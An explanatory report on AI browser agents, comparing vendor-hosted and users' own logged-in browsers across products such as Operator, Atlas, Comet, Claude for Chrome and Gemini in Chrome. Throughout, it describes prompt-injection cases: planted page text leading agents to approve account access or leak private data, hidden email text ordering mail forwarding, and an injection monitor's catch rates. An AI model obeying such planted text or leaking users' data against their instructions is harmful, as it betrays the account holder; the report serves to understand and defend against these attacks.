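# AI browser agents: from vendor-hosted browsers to users' logged-in browsers

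## What is a browser agent, and what does a logged-in session give it?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or filing an expense claim, and the agent works through the websites involved. The sites don't need a special connection because the agent uses the same buttons and forms as a person.

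Commercial browser agents run either in a remote browser on the vendor's servers or in the user's own browser. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a remote browser, separate from the user's device and its browser data. Within a year, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, OpenAI's Atlas and Google's Gemini in Chrome had put an agent in the user's own browser, where the user is usually already signed in to their accounts. This saves the user from signing in again, but it also gives the agent access to those accounts, and a stranger can sometimes steer the agent with text on a web page. How vendors weighed access against isolation depends on cookies, sessions and the rules browsers use to keep websites apart, all of which are much older than AI agents.

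### The agent loop

A browser agent works in a repeating cycle. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, describes three steps. Software adds a screenshot of the current page to the model's input. The model reasons about what to do next, with earlier screenshots and actions still in its context. It then outputs an action, such as a click, a scroll or typing, and the browser carries it out. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user, such as login details.

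Screenshots are only one way to show a model a page. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) used an open-source framework that converts each page into structured input for the model, which responds with one or more commands: navigate, click, type or finish.

In either version the model and the browser are separate pieces of software, often on separate machines, so the model doesn't determine where the browser runs. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a setup in which the model returns a list of actions and the developer's own program runs them in a browser or other computer environment, then sends back a new screenshot. Microsoft's *Computer use* guide calls for developers to supply a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one) or a similar enclosure for testing.

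Commercial agents usually keep this split and run the model on the vendor's servers in both designs, so an agent in the user's own browser still sends the content of the pages it reads to those servers. The designs differ in where the browser runs and whose data it holds.

### What a session cookie does

A website usually asks for a password once and then keeps the user signed in, so they don't have to enter it at every click. MDN's *Session management*, a page of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, describes the usual sequence. When the user signs in, the server records the sign-in and generates a session ID. The browser stores the ID and sends it with every later request, and the server looks it up to decide what the request may do. The ID is usually kept in a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores for a site and automatically sends with requests to that site.

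The server checks whether the browser holds the session ID. Under NIST's *Session Management* rules, part of the US standards agency's guidance on digital identity, a session is maintained through a secret that the server issues at sign-in. Whoever controls the browser can use that secret. When an agent clicks "Send" in a signed-in mailbox, the browser attaches the session cookie, and nothing in the cookie distinguishes the agent's click from the owner's. The agent does not need to know the password or read the cookie. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that work as browser extensions, reports that such agents cannot read the browser's saved passwords but can use autofill to sign in to other sites.

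Sessions have limits. NIST requires one timeout on total duration and another on inactivity. Activity resets the inactivity timeout, so an agent's clicks would presumably keep it from expiring, just as a person's would. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the technical standard for cookies, suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier. A site can also ask for the password again before a sensitive step. Some newer systems bind a session to one device, so that a thief who copies the cookie cannot use it elsewhere. This would not stop an agent inside the browser, because the browser would supply the proof of the device on the agent's behalf.

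Barth also described cookies as a form of "ambient authority", a weakness that browser agents would inherit. The web address names the target of a request and the cookie supplies the permission, but the browser attaches the cookie even if somebody else chose the target. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The best-known web attack of this kind is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. Websites defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. Hossen points out that this check doesn't stop an agent, because the agent opens and submits the site's own form.

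An attacker then needs little to misuse the account, as Hossen's experiment shows. In one scenario, the user asked the agent only to summarise a page, but text planted on that page led it to a consent screen, where it approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. With no defence in place, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. The test server did not require a password or a second confirmation, so the result measures how readily the agents take such actions more than how a real service would respond. Still, consent screens are meant to be approved by the account holder, and the third party's access continues after the agent leaves the site.

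### Origins, and how an agent crosses them

A browser that holds cookies for many sites has to keep those sites from reading each other's data. Under the same-origin rule, a script on one origin cannot read data from another. An origin, as web.dev's *Same-origin policy* defines it, is the combination of scheme, host and port, so changing "http" to "https", dropping the "www", or moving from port 80 to port 8080 produces a different origin. *Same-origin policy (SOP)*, a tutorial from the web security company PortSwigger, explains that requests from one site to another can carry the user's session cookies, so without the rule a malicious page could fetch and read the visitor's Gmail messages.

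The same-origin policy constrains scripts, so it doesn't stop a person or an agent from copying a booking reference out of an email and into an airline's form. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, explain that an agent carries data between sites through its interaction history, the record of the user's instructions and of what the agent has seen and done. Data from the first site is still in that record when the agent starts typing on the second. Users often want this. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

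Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the route. Their agents first handled private information on imitation bank, email or pharmacy pages, then visited a second site containing planted instructions to disclose it. Atlas wrote the exact private data into the second site in about two thirds of its 150 runs. Each pairing of sites had only three runs, so the overall rate is more reliable than the rate for any single pairing.

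The results without planted text are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues saw no such copying when an agent visited two clean pages in turn. They saw it every time when the second page displayed the first inside a frame and the user asked for a summary of the whole page, but that setup is fairly unusual. They counted only exact copies of the data, so they would have missed information that crossed in other ways.

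*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's choices reveal about its user. In one task, the agent reads a membership list and learns which trade union the user belongs to. It then registers the user for an event on another site, where it can register through one of several organisations, including that union, or through none. Either route completes the task, and the user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. Agents that had learned the affiliation registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions. Across all the kinds of secret tested, agents revealed the secret in 61.1% of sessions. The experiment involved no attacker. To distinguish leaks from choices the agents would have made anyway, the researchers also ran the second part of the task with agents that had learned nothing beforehand.

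All of this can happen in a remote browser too, since the agent carries the information in its context, but the user's own browser gives the agent access to more information. Parker, writing for Chrome's security team, says that an unrestricted agent controlled by an attacker effectively bypasses the browser's separation of sites, and that the impact can be severe in a local browser with logged-in accounts.

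### Prompt injection and the conditions for theft

The usual way to take control of an agent is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for instructions and follows them against the user's wishes. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that this works because the user's request and the text of the page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably tell which instructions came from whom. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, where someone talks a model into producing material that it should refuse.

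Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email contains white text on a white background, which the agent can read but the user cannot see. The text tells the agent to first forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Anthropic, which sells such an agent, says browsers make the problem worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain such text, and because a misled agent can take many different actions in a browser. An attacker doesn't need to own a website and can place the text in a product review.

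Willison's "trifecta" is a test for when an injection can lead to data theft. An attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Loading an image or opening a link is enough to send data out, because the requested address can contain the stolen data.

An agent in the user's own browser meets all three of Willison's conditions unless something restricts it. It can reach the user's private data, reading the web exposes it to untrusted content, and it can send data out by opening a web address. Of the three, access to private data is the one vendors can limit most without giving up the product, for example by running the agent in a fresh remote browser that has none of the user's cookies. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid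 combining the three conditions. His conditions cover only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out might still delete files, spend money or approve an access request.

### Four choices, and a count of ten accounts

People often discuss "local" and "remote" agents as if the location decided the risk. A vendor or user in fact makes four separate choices:

- where the browser runs
- which browser profile it uses, meaning the cookies, saved passwords, history and settings that a browser keeps for one user
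- which accounts are signed in
- who approves the agent's actions

Where a browser runs does not determine whether it is logged in to the user's accounts. A user can sign in to all their accounts inside a remote browser, and a browser on a laptop can start from an empty profile. Location does not determine whether the agent asks for approval either. Operator ran remotely, and OpenAI trained its model to ask before submitting an order or sending an email, and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as webmail. Chrome's agent runs on the user's device and, by Parker's account, also tries to pause before purchases and messages.

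Suppose a user is signed in to ten sites, including a mailbox, a bank, a pharmacy and an office-supplies shop, and asks an agent to reorder printer ink. The task requires only the shop, but a product review there contains a prompt injection, which succeeds. The count below assumes that each site has its own login and that every session is live.

| Where the browser runs | Profile | Signed-in accounts | Accounts the hijacked agent can reach |
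|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | Fresh | The shop | 1 |
| User's device | The user's own | All ten | 10 |
| User's device | Separate and empty | The shop | 1 |
| Vendor's servers | Kept from earlier tasks | All ten | 10 |

The first row shows a typical remote browser, and the second shows a typical user's own browser with no further limits. The second browser exposes nine accounts that the task doesn't need. The last two rows swap the locations, but the counts still depend on which accounts are signed in. Location matters mostly because the user's own browser includes the user's profile by default.

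Real counts will differ from these. Expired sessions lower the ten, and autofill can raise it by giving access to sites where the user has a saved password but no live session. The one in the first row may also be too low. Many sites let people sign in through an identity provider, such as a Google account, and NIST notes that a live session at the provider can produce a new sign-in at another site without asking the user to authenticate again. If the user signed in to the shop that way, the fresh remote browser now holds a session that may open several of the other nine accounts. Access to a mailbox can also open other accounts, since password-reset messages arrive there. The accounts also differ in importance, and one bank login may matter more than all the others combined.

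Approval rules don't change these counts. An agent that must ask before it buys anything can still open the pharmacy account and read it, and once the contents are in its context, it may need only a link to send them out. To lower the count of ten, a vendor has to restrict which sites the agent can open or read during a task, as Google later set out to do with origin limits in Chrome.

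## Why did the first products run the agent in a browser on the vendor's servers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each kept an early agent out of the user's own browser. Anthropic did so for security, and Google moved its agent to the cloud largely because testers wanted to keep using their browser while the agent worked. OpenAI gave no reason when it launched Operator, so outsiders can only infer one.

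### Anthropic's container

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use to developers in public beta. The feature lets Claude models operate a computer through screenshots, mouse movements and typing. Willison noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) that Anthropic did not host a machine for it. Developers started Anthropic's demonstration with one command, and it ran on their own computer inside a container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The container held Ubuntu Linux and its own Firefox browser, which had none of the developer's cookies, so the agent started without access to their accounts.

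Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, advised developers to use a container or virtual machine with few privileges to prevent accidents and attacks on the system. It also advised them to keep login details and other sensitive data away from the model to prevent theft. Anthropic further suggested limiting the agent to a list of approved sites and asking a person to confirm important actions. Developers could ignore this advice and connect the model to an ordinary desktop.

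The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon showed why running the agent on an ordinary desktop would be unwise. According to Willison, Rehberger's attack was a web page with instructions for the agent to download a file called "Support Tool" and launch it. The container separates such a program from the developer's files, which the program could reach on an ordinary desktop.

Accidents were a realistic worry too, and an agent that fails often is worth isolating even if nobody attacks it. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that while staff were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording with a wrong click and lost the footage. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people generally score 70 to 75%.

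### Operator and takeover mode

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent worked in a remote browser that the user could watch and take over at any time. Users could also run several tasks at once by opening several conversations.

The remote browser lacked the user's cookies, so the user needed a way to sign in there. OpenAI's Operator had a takeover mode for this. When a site asked for a password or payment details, or showed a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software), Operator handed control to the user, who typed directly into the remote browser. OpenAI says Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered.

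Takeover mode therefore hid the password from the model, but the agent could use the account once the user handed back control. The settings included a button for logging out of every site at once, which suggests that logged-in sessions could continue after a task ended.

### Confirmations, watch mode, refusals and the monitor

The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on Operator, considers three sources of harm: a user who requests something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that attacks the agent. Several safeguards guarded against both mistakes and attacks.

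The model's mistakes alone gave OpenAI good reason to train it to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling likely tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it.

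Operator required users to supervise it on sensitive sites, a rule OpenAI called "watch mode". It paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task when they returned. OpenAI later reused the idea in Atlas.

Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions and stock trades. It refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a test set that OpenAI had generated. The last safeguard was a separate model that monitored the screen for signs of prompt injection and paused the task if it found any.

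### How OpenAI tested prompt injection

OpenAI assembled 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of its model. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions in the model's prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%, or about seven of the 31.

The success rate of real attacks could be higher or lower than 23%. OpenAI picked attacks that were already known to work, which pushes the figure up. But it also knew about those attacks while building its defences, so a new attack might do better. The scenarios also varied in seriousness. OpenAI reviewed them by hand and found only one remaining case that it considered truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

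In a separate test, the monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from sessions in which testers tried to break the product, and the one it missed did not work on Operator. OpenAI had raised the share it caught from 79% to 99% within a day after testers found new attacks in one session. The 79% may be a better guide to how well the monitor would catch new attacks.

OpenAI did not establish that the model and the monitor fail independently, or that its test sets represent real attacks. Without both assumptions, the two results (23% of attacks fool the model and 1% escape the monitor) can't be multiplied to conclude that only two or three attacks in a thousand would get past both. An attacker who found a page that beat both could also use it on many users. OpenAI's outside testers worked partly with mock websites and emails to avoid doing real harm, and the company acknowledges that their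 findings may not capture the worst cases.

### o3 Operator and ChatGPT agent

On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its newer reasoning model, o3. OpenAI (2025) reports in an addendum to the o3 system card that the new version kept the same layers of safeguards. Susceptibility on the injection test fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario out of 31. The confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%, and the model now asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set.

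The better model therefore made little difference to prompt injection. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the primary layer of defence, so the product still depended heavily on software outside the agent.

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. It still used a remote browser, takeover mode, confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says cookies persisted across sessions "for convenience, just like a regular browser".

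Because the hosted browser kept cookies between sessions, each new login weakened its isolation from the user's accounts a little. A user who never logged out could end up with as many accounts open in it as in their own browser, and those accounts would be just as exposed to a prompt injection.

ChatGPT agent could also use connectors, which OpenAI calls apps, to read data from services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. A connector gave the agent access to a user's mailbox even if the user had never opened it in the remote browser. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now offers a separate cloud browser.

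### What the remote browser protected

The remote browser kept a hijacked agent away from the user's device and from any accounts the user had not signed in to in that browser. If a malicious page caused the agent to download a program, the file would be saved on the vendor's machine, not the user's laptop. The agent also couldn't search the laptop for files such as tax returns.

The remote browser gave no such protection to accounts the user had signed in to there. If an email in an open mailbox contained a prompt injection, whether it succeeded depended on the model, the monitor and the user's attention.

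An agent with access to a user's email could also put the user's other accounts at risk. OpenAI's help page gives the example of an agent that reads a user's calendar and email to plan a group dinner. A malicious comment on a restaurant page contains instructions for the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site.

Remote hosting also put more of the user's data on the vendor's servers, including cookies from sign-ins and the screenshots the agent worked from. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of its staff and contractors could view the material for purposes such as investigating abuse. Takeover mode kept passwords out of the screenshots, but pages the agent read after the login could still appear in them.

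### What isolation cost the user

The most obvious drawback was that users had to log in to sites again in the remote browser, even if they were already signed in on their own computer. Persistent cookies made this less frequent, but OpenAI advised people to log out when they finished and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. Doing so meant signing in again the next time, but staying logged in left the agent with access to more accounts.

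The safeguards also interrupted the work. A task could stop for a login, a CAPTCHA, a confirmation or a warning from the monitor, and ChatGPT agent sometimes failed to resume after the user had taken over. The monitor raised false alarms on only 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, but if these fell at random, a task of thirty screens would have about a one in ten chance of an unnecessary pause. Watch mode required the user to stay on the page while the agent worked through their email. Most of these interruptions came from the approval rules and would have occurred in a local browser too, and only the extra logins were caused by the remote browser.

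The remote browser also had no access to the user's open tabs or browsing history, so a user who wanted help with a page had to describe it or supply its address. The address alone was not enough if the page required a login. Some websites block automated visitors, and OpenAI published instructions for site owners who wanted to let its agent in.

### Project Mariner went the other way

Google's Project Mariner began in the user's browser and moved to the cloud, so it doesn't fit a simple account in which vendors started with remote browsers for safety and later moved into users' own browsers for convenience.

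Google announced Mariner in December 2024, about six weeks before Operator. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* describes it as an experimental Chrome extension for trusted testers. The agent could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. Google presented both restrictions as ways to keep people involved. Google was also training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over any it found in emails, documents or websites.

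At its I/O conference in May 2025, Google (2025) announced that Mariner could work on several tasks at once. The new version ran in browsers on virtual machines. Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025) reported that it was available to subscribers to the new AI Ultra plan. Google's help page for this version, *How to use Project Mariner*, limits it to adults in the United States and allows up to ten simultaneous tasks. Mariner now had a "take over" mode for passwords and payment details, similar to Operator's.

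Jaclyn Konzelmann, who was responsible for Mariner at Google Labs, explained the move a week later in *Google I/O Afterparty*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Testers enjoyed watching the agent control the mouse but soon asked, "Can I please use my browser again?" She called this one of the big motivations for running tasks in the background on virtual machines, and did not mention security in her explanation.

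Safety may still have contributed indirectly. Google had confined the agent to the active tab, so testers could not read something in another tab while it worked. Moving the work to a virtual machine removed this inconvenience without giving the agent control of background tabs in the user's own browser. Konzelmann also expected an agent to eventually run in the background on the user's device, and said this would be important for some types of task.

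When Mariner moved to virtual machines, it had less information about what the user was doing. Google tried to restore some of it with a companion extension that could see the user's open tabs. In Konzelmann's example, a user has a chicken recipe open and asks Mariner to add the ingredients to an Instacart order. The user selects the recipe tab, and Mariner opens the same page on its virtual machine. This works well for a public recipe, but the virtual machine would presumably need its own logged-in session to open a page behind a login.

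Mariner's virtual machines were also meant for use with private accounts. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page describes the agent finding a furniture order in an email inbox and then hiring someone to assemble the furniture. In another example, the agent looks through Google Drive for a family recipe. Both tasks bring private data into the remote browser, along with content from other sites.

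Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, according to a landing page notice reported by Digital Trends (2026). Two months earlier, Wired had reported that Google had moved staff off the project. Many of its features went into Gemini Agent and the Gemini API, Google's service for developers. Android Authority's report on the closure dates Mariner's introduction to I/O 2025, but testers had been using the Chrome extension for about five months by then.

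### What can be inferred about OpenAI

The strongest evidence that OpenAI cared about isolation is in the Operator system card. OpenAI expected to offer developers the same model and warned that this would create new ways to attack, because the model could then control entire computers and not only browsers. OpenAI evidently thought that confining the model to a browser limited the possible damage. The warning does not show that OpenAI chose a remote browser to keep the agent away from users' existing logins.

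Other evidence suggests isolation was not the main reason. The system card describes refusals, confirmations, watch mode, the monitor and blocks on certain websites, but it does not list the remote browser as a safeguard. The launch post does not present separation from the user's accounts as a benefit. OpenAI also let logins accumulate in ChatGPT agent's remote browser for convenience, which would be odd if the main purpose had been to keep accounts out of the agent's reach.

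Hosting the browser also had practical advantages. A remote browser can run several tasks at once without taking over the user's screen, and the user doesn't have to install a new browser or an extension. ChatGPT agent worked from a phone and could repeat a task every day, week or month, which is easier if the browser works when the user's laptop is off. OpenAI could also maintain one standard environment for everyone. Any of these advantages could have justified hosting the browser, even without the threat of prompt injection.

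## Which agents moved into users' own browsers, and how do they reach accounts?

In July 2025, the month OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT, Perplexity began selling a browser with an agent that worked on the user's own device. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed within seven months. All four agents can act in accounts where the user is signed in. An agent added to someone's existing Chrome can use their logged-in sessions immediately, while a newly installed browser may have none until the user signs in to sites.

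### Four launches in seven months

The AI search company Perplexity gave some Windows users a test version of its Comet browser in June 2025, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. It released Comet to subscribers to its Max plan on 9 July. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity had introduced the plan a week earlier, that Comet ran on Windows and macOS, and that people on a waitlist would get it over the summer. Perplexity made Comet free worldwide about three months after the launch, PPC Land reported.

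Anthropic started with far fewer people, releasing a Chrome extension called Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company asked for trusted testers whose work was not safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites. It said it would admit more people as its safeguards improved. *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record that access expanded to 10,000 users on 16 September, everyone left on the Max waitlist on 29 September, all Max subscribers on 24 November and all paying subscribers on 18 December, when the product was still in beta.

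OpenAI released Atlas worldwide on 21 October 2025, but only for macOS. ChatGPT users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could use the browser, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) limited "agent mode" to a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users. Atlas lasted less than ten months, and OpenAI told users to export their bookmarks before 9 August 2026.

Google launched last, although it had given Project Mariner's testers an agent in Chrome in December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) dates the launch of "auto browse", which lets Gemini in Chrome carry out tasks, to 28 January 2026. Tabriz's *The new era of browsing* announced it as a preview for US subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. A later version of Google's help page lists daily limits of 20 tasks for Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra subscribers.

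| Product | Release date | Route | Default login state | Who could use the agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 9 July 2025 | New browser | Sites where the user has signed in within Comet | Perplexity Max subscribers, then people on the waitlist |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025 | Extension | The user's existing Chrome logins | 1,000 Anthropic Max subscribers |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | New browser | The user's Atlas logins, with a logged-out mode as an option | ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business users on macOS |
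| Gemini in Chrome (auto browse) | 28 January 2026 | Built in by the browser's maker | The user's existing Chrome logins | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US |

The table's default for Atlas is based on OpenAI's description of agent mode, which works in the user's current browsing session unless the user chooses otherwise. OpenAI's documentation does not explicitly state a default.

Measurements by outside researchers support the division between these products and the remote browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) examined browser fingerprints, the technical details a website can read about a visitor's browser and device. ChatGPT agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels throughout the experiments, while Atlas, Claude and Comet reported the properties of the Mac the researchers had installed them on, including its screen size and eight processor cores.

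### A new browser: Comet and Atlas

Comet and Atlas are built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, which makes switching from Chrome fairly easy. PPC Land reported that Comet supports Chrome extensions, and EMARKETER's *Comet browser turns AI into a tool for shopping and site navigation* describes importing bookmarks, extensions and history from Chrome in a few clicks.

Controlling the whole browser gives a vendor a free hand in how the agent reads and acts. Researchers at the security company Zenity took Comet apart to see what Perplexity had done with it. The model runs on Perplexity's servers, and according to Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a task passes through these steps:

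1. The user types a request in Comet's side panel, which sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. If the model needs to use a web page, the server sends a task back to the side panel. The panel passes it to an extension that Perplexity ships with the browser.
3. The extension opens a second connection to the servers, reserved for controlling the browser.
4. To read the page, the extension uses Chrome's debugging interface, a set of commands meant for developers who inspect and test websites. It obtains the page's accessibility tree, the outline of text, links and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers, and sends it to the model with a reference number for each element.
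5. The model replies with an action, such as a click on element 32, and the extension carries it out.

The extension can also send the full text of a page or a screenshot, and the model can give screen coordinates instead of a reference number. Agents usually work from either text or images. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a study of security in agentic browsers, explains that an agent working from text picks an element by its label, while one working from images has to work out where on the screen to click.

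An agent in the user's own browser can send the vendor a detailed copy of a signed-in page without including the session cookie. If the page is a bank statement, the accessibility tree contains the balances. Comet also includes an extension that gives Perplexity's web app access to browsing history, frequently visited sites and the contents of tabs for use in suggestions, so Perplexity can draw on pages unrelated to the task.

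OpenAI has published less about how Atlas works internally. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser. Users could hide individual sites from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar, and OpenAI did not train its models on the pages they visited unless they agreed. An optional feature, browser memories, saved details from visited pages for use in later chats, including tasks in agent mode.

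At launch, users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and history into Atlas, but not the cookies that would have kept them logged in to sites. OpenAI added cookie import from Chrome on 15 January 2026, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026). It also barred the agent from using saved passwords and autofill, so even someone who imported everything on launch day had an agent with almost no accounts to act in. They had to sign in to each site once in Atlas, perhaps with an imported password, and the agent could then use that session.

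The January update removed most of this delay. New users could now copy live sessions from Chrome along with their other Chrome data, at least for sites that accept a copied cookie. By then OpenAI had also added multiple profiles, each with its own cookies, so a user could keep one profile for the agent and sign in to only a few sites there.

Users could also start the agent in logged-out mode, where it ignores existing cookies and signs in to an account only with the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. This mode is similar to the fresh remote browser that Operator offered, except that it runs on the user's device.

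### An extension: Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome needs no import because it works inside the user's existing browser. If the user is signed in to a mailbox, a calendar and an expenses system when they install the extension, Claude can use all three right away, subject to Anthropic's site permissions and blocked categories.

An extension must request permissions from Chrome, which makes its powers easier to see than those of a new browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains each permission. "Scripting" lets Claude read the text of web pages. "Debugger" lets it click, type and take screenshots through the same interface that Comet's extension uses. "Tabs" lets it open, close and switch between tabs. Claude can read the user's current tab, and since September 2025 users have been able to drag other tabs into a group that it can see and work across.

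Page text and screenshots go to Anthropic, where the model runs. The independent developer sshh12 read the extension's code and found, in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, that it called the model directly from the browser using Anthropic's standard software development kit. In newer versions, the side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, and the session is hosted in the cloud. A user can start a task in Chrome and continue the conversation on a phone, but the agent still uses the logged-in browser on their computer.

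Anthropic uses the password manager 1Password, in a test version for macOS, to log Claude in to some sites where the user has no live session. When Claude reaches a login page, it can request the login. The user approves each request with a fingerprint or face scan, and 1Password fills in the details without showing Claude the password. The user does not have to take over the browser to type them.

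### Built in by the browser's maker: Gemini in Chrome

Google could add an agent to Chrome without asking anyone to switch browsers or install an extension. Gemini in Chrome uses the user's existing profile, so, like Claude's extension, it starts with the user's logged-in sessions. Google Cloud presents this as an advantage for people who use Chrome at work, because the browser already holds the context of their workday, including shared tabs and open documents.

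Auto browse can also use Google Password Manager, which is built into Chrome, to sign in to accounts where the user isn't already logged in. In a demonstration described by SiliconANGLE (2026), Parisa Tabriz, Google's vice president for Chrome, asked the agent to reorder a grey jacket. The agent asked for her permission, signed in to the shop with her saved details and searched for the jacket. 9to5Google reported that the model doesn't have direct access to the stored passwords. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, users can review the sites where they have allowed automatic sign-in and withdraw permission from any of them.

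At launch, Atlas's agent was limited to open sessions and sites the user signed in to by hand. Chrome's agent can potentially reach any site with a saved password if the user agrees first, which expands its reach considerably for a user with many saved passwords.

Google's agent runs each task in its own tab, marked with an icon, and the user can keep working in other tabs. Google had moved Mariner to virtual machines partly because users couldn't keep browsing while it worked on their own devices. Since September 2025, Claude has also been able to continue a task after the user switches tabs, as long as Chrome stays open. An agent in a remote browser can keep working even when the user's laptop is closed.

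On its help page for auto browse, Google does not specify which parts of a page go to its servers, but it warns that the agent can pass information from the chat to websites, including private information from connected services such as Gmail. Users can find the sites the agent visited in their Chrome history, each with its own icon. OpenAI left pages visited in agent mode out of Atlas's history, which kept the list tidy but removed one simple way to check what the agent had done.

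### One grocery order, two designs

OpenAI introduced Atlas with the example of a dinner party, in which the user gives ChatGPT a recipe and asks it to find a grocery shop, put the ingredients in a cart and order them. Comparing this with the same job in Operator shows where the user's own browser saves effort, assuming the user has chosen a shop that requires an account, the account already holds their address and card, and no CAPTCHA appears.

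In Operator, the user pastes in the recipe or gives its address, because the agent can't see their open tabs. Operator opens the shop's site in its remote browser, which has no cookie for the site, so it reaches a login page. It hands control to the user, who types the password in takeover mode and hands control back. Operator then fills the cart and asks for confirmation before placing the order.

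In Atlas, the user can start from the tab with the recipe. If they have already signed in to the shop in Atlas, the browser sends the session cookie and the shop opens their account. The agent fills the cart and, if it behaves as OpenAI intended, asks for confirmation before buying.

The counts below are inferred from OpenAI's descriptions of the two products, not from a trial. A handover is a point where the user has to take control of the agent's browser and then give it back.

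| Starting point | Sign-ins | Handovers | Confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first visit to the shop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator, still signed in from an earlier task | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Atlas, newly installed, no cookies imported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Atlas, user already signed in to the shop | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Atlas, logged-out mode | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Atlas saves one sign-in and one handover on the first order, but only if the user has already signed in to the shop in Atlas. On repeat orders, a remote browser that keeps its cookies works just as well. Atlas users sign in during ordinary browsing and the agent can use those logins later, while Operator users have to sign in specifically for the agent. Someone who orders from the same shop each week would hardly notice the difference, but someone whose tasks involve a different account each time would notice it a lot.

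Other details could change the counts. If the shop asked for a card number, the user would have to take over in Operator to enter it, and probably in Atlas too, since OpenAI did not let the agent use autofill. If the user wanted only a filled cart, neither design would need a sign-in or handover at the many shops that allow this without a login. Chrome's agent could avoid the login handover even if the user had been logged out of the shop, as long as Google Password Manager had the password and the user gave permission. But Google says the agent may still ask the user to take over and complete the payment.

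The agent was still slow, even with fewer handovers. Futurism relayed an early account in which Atlas took ten minutes to add three items to an Amazon cart.

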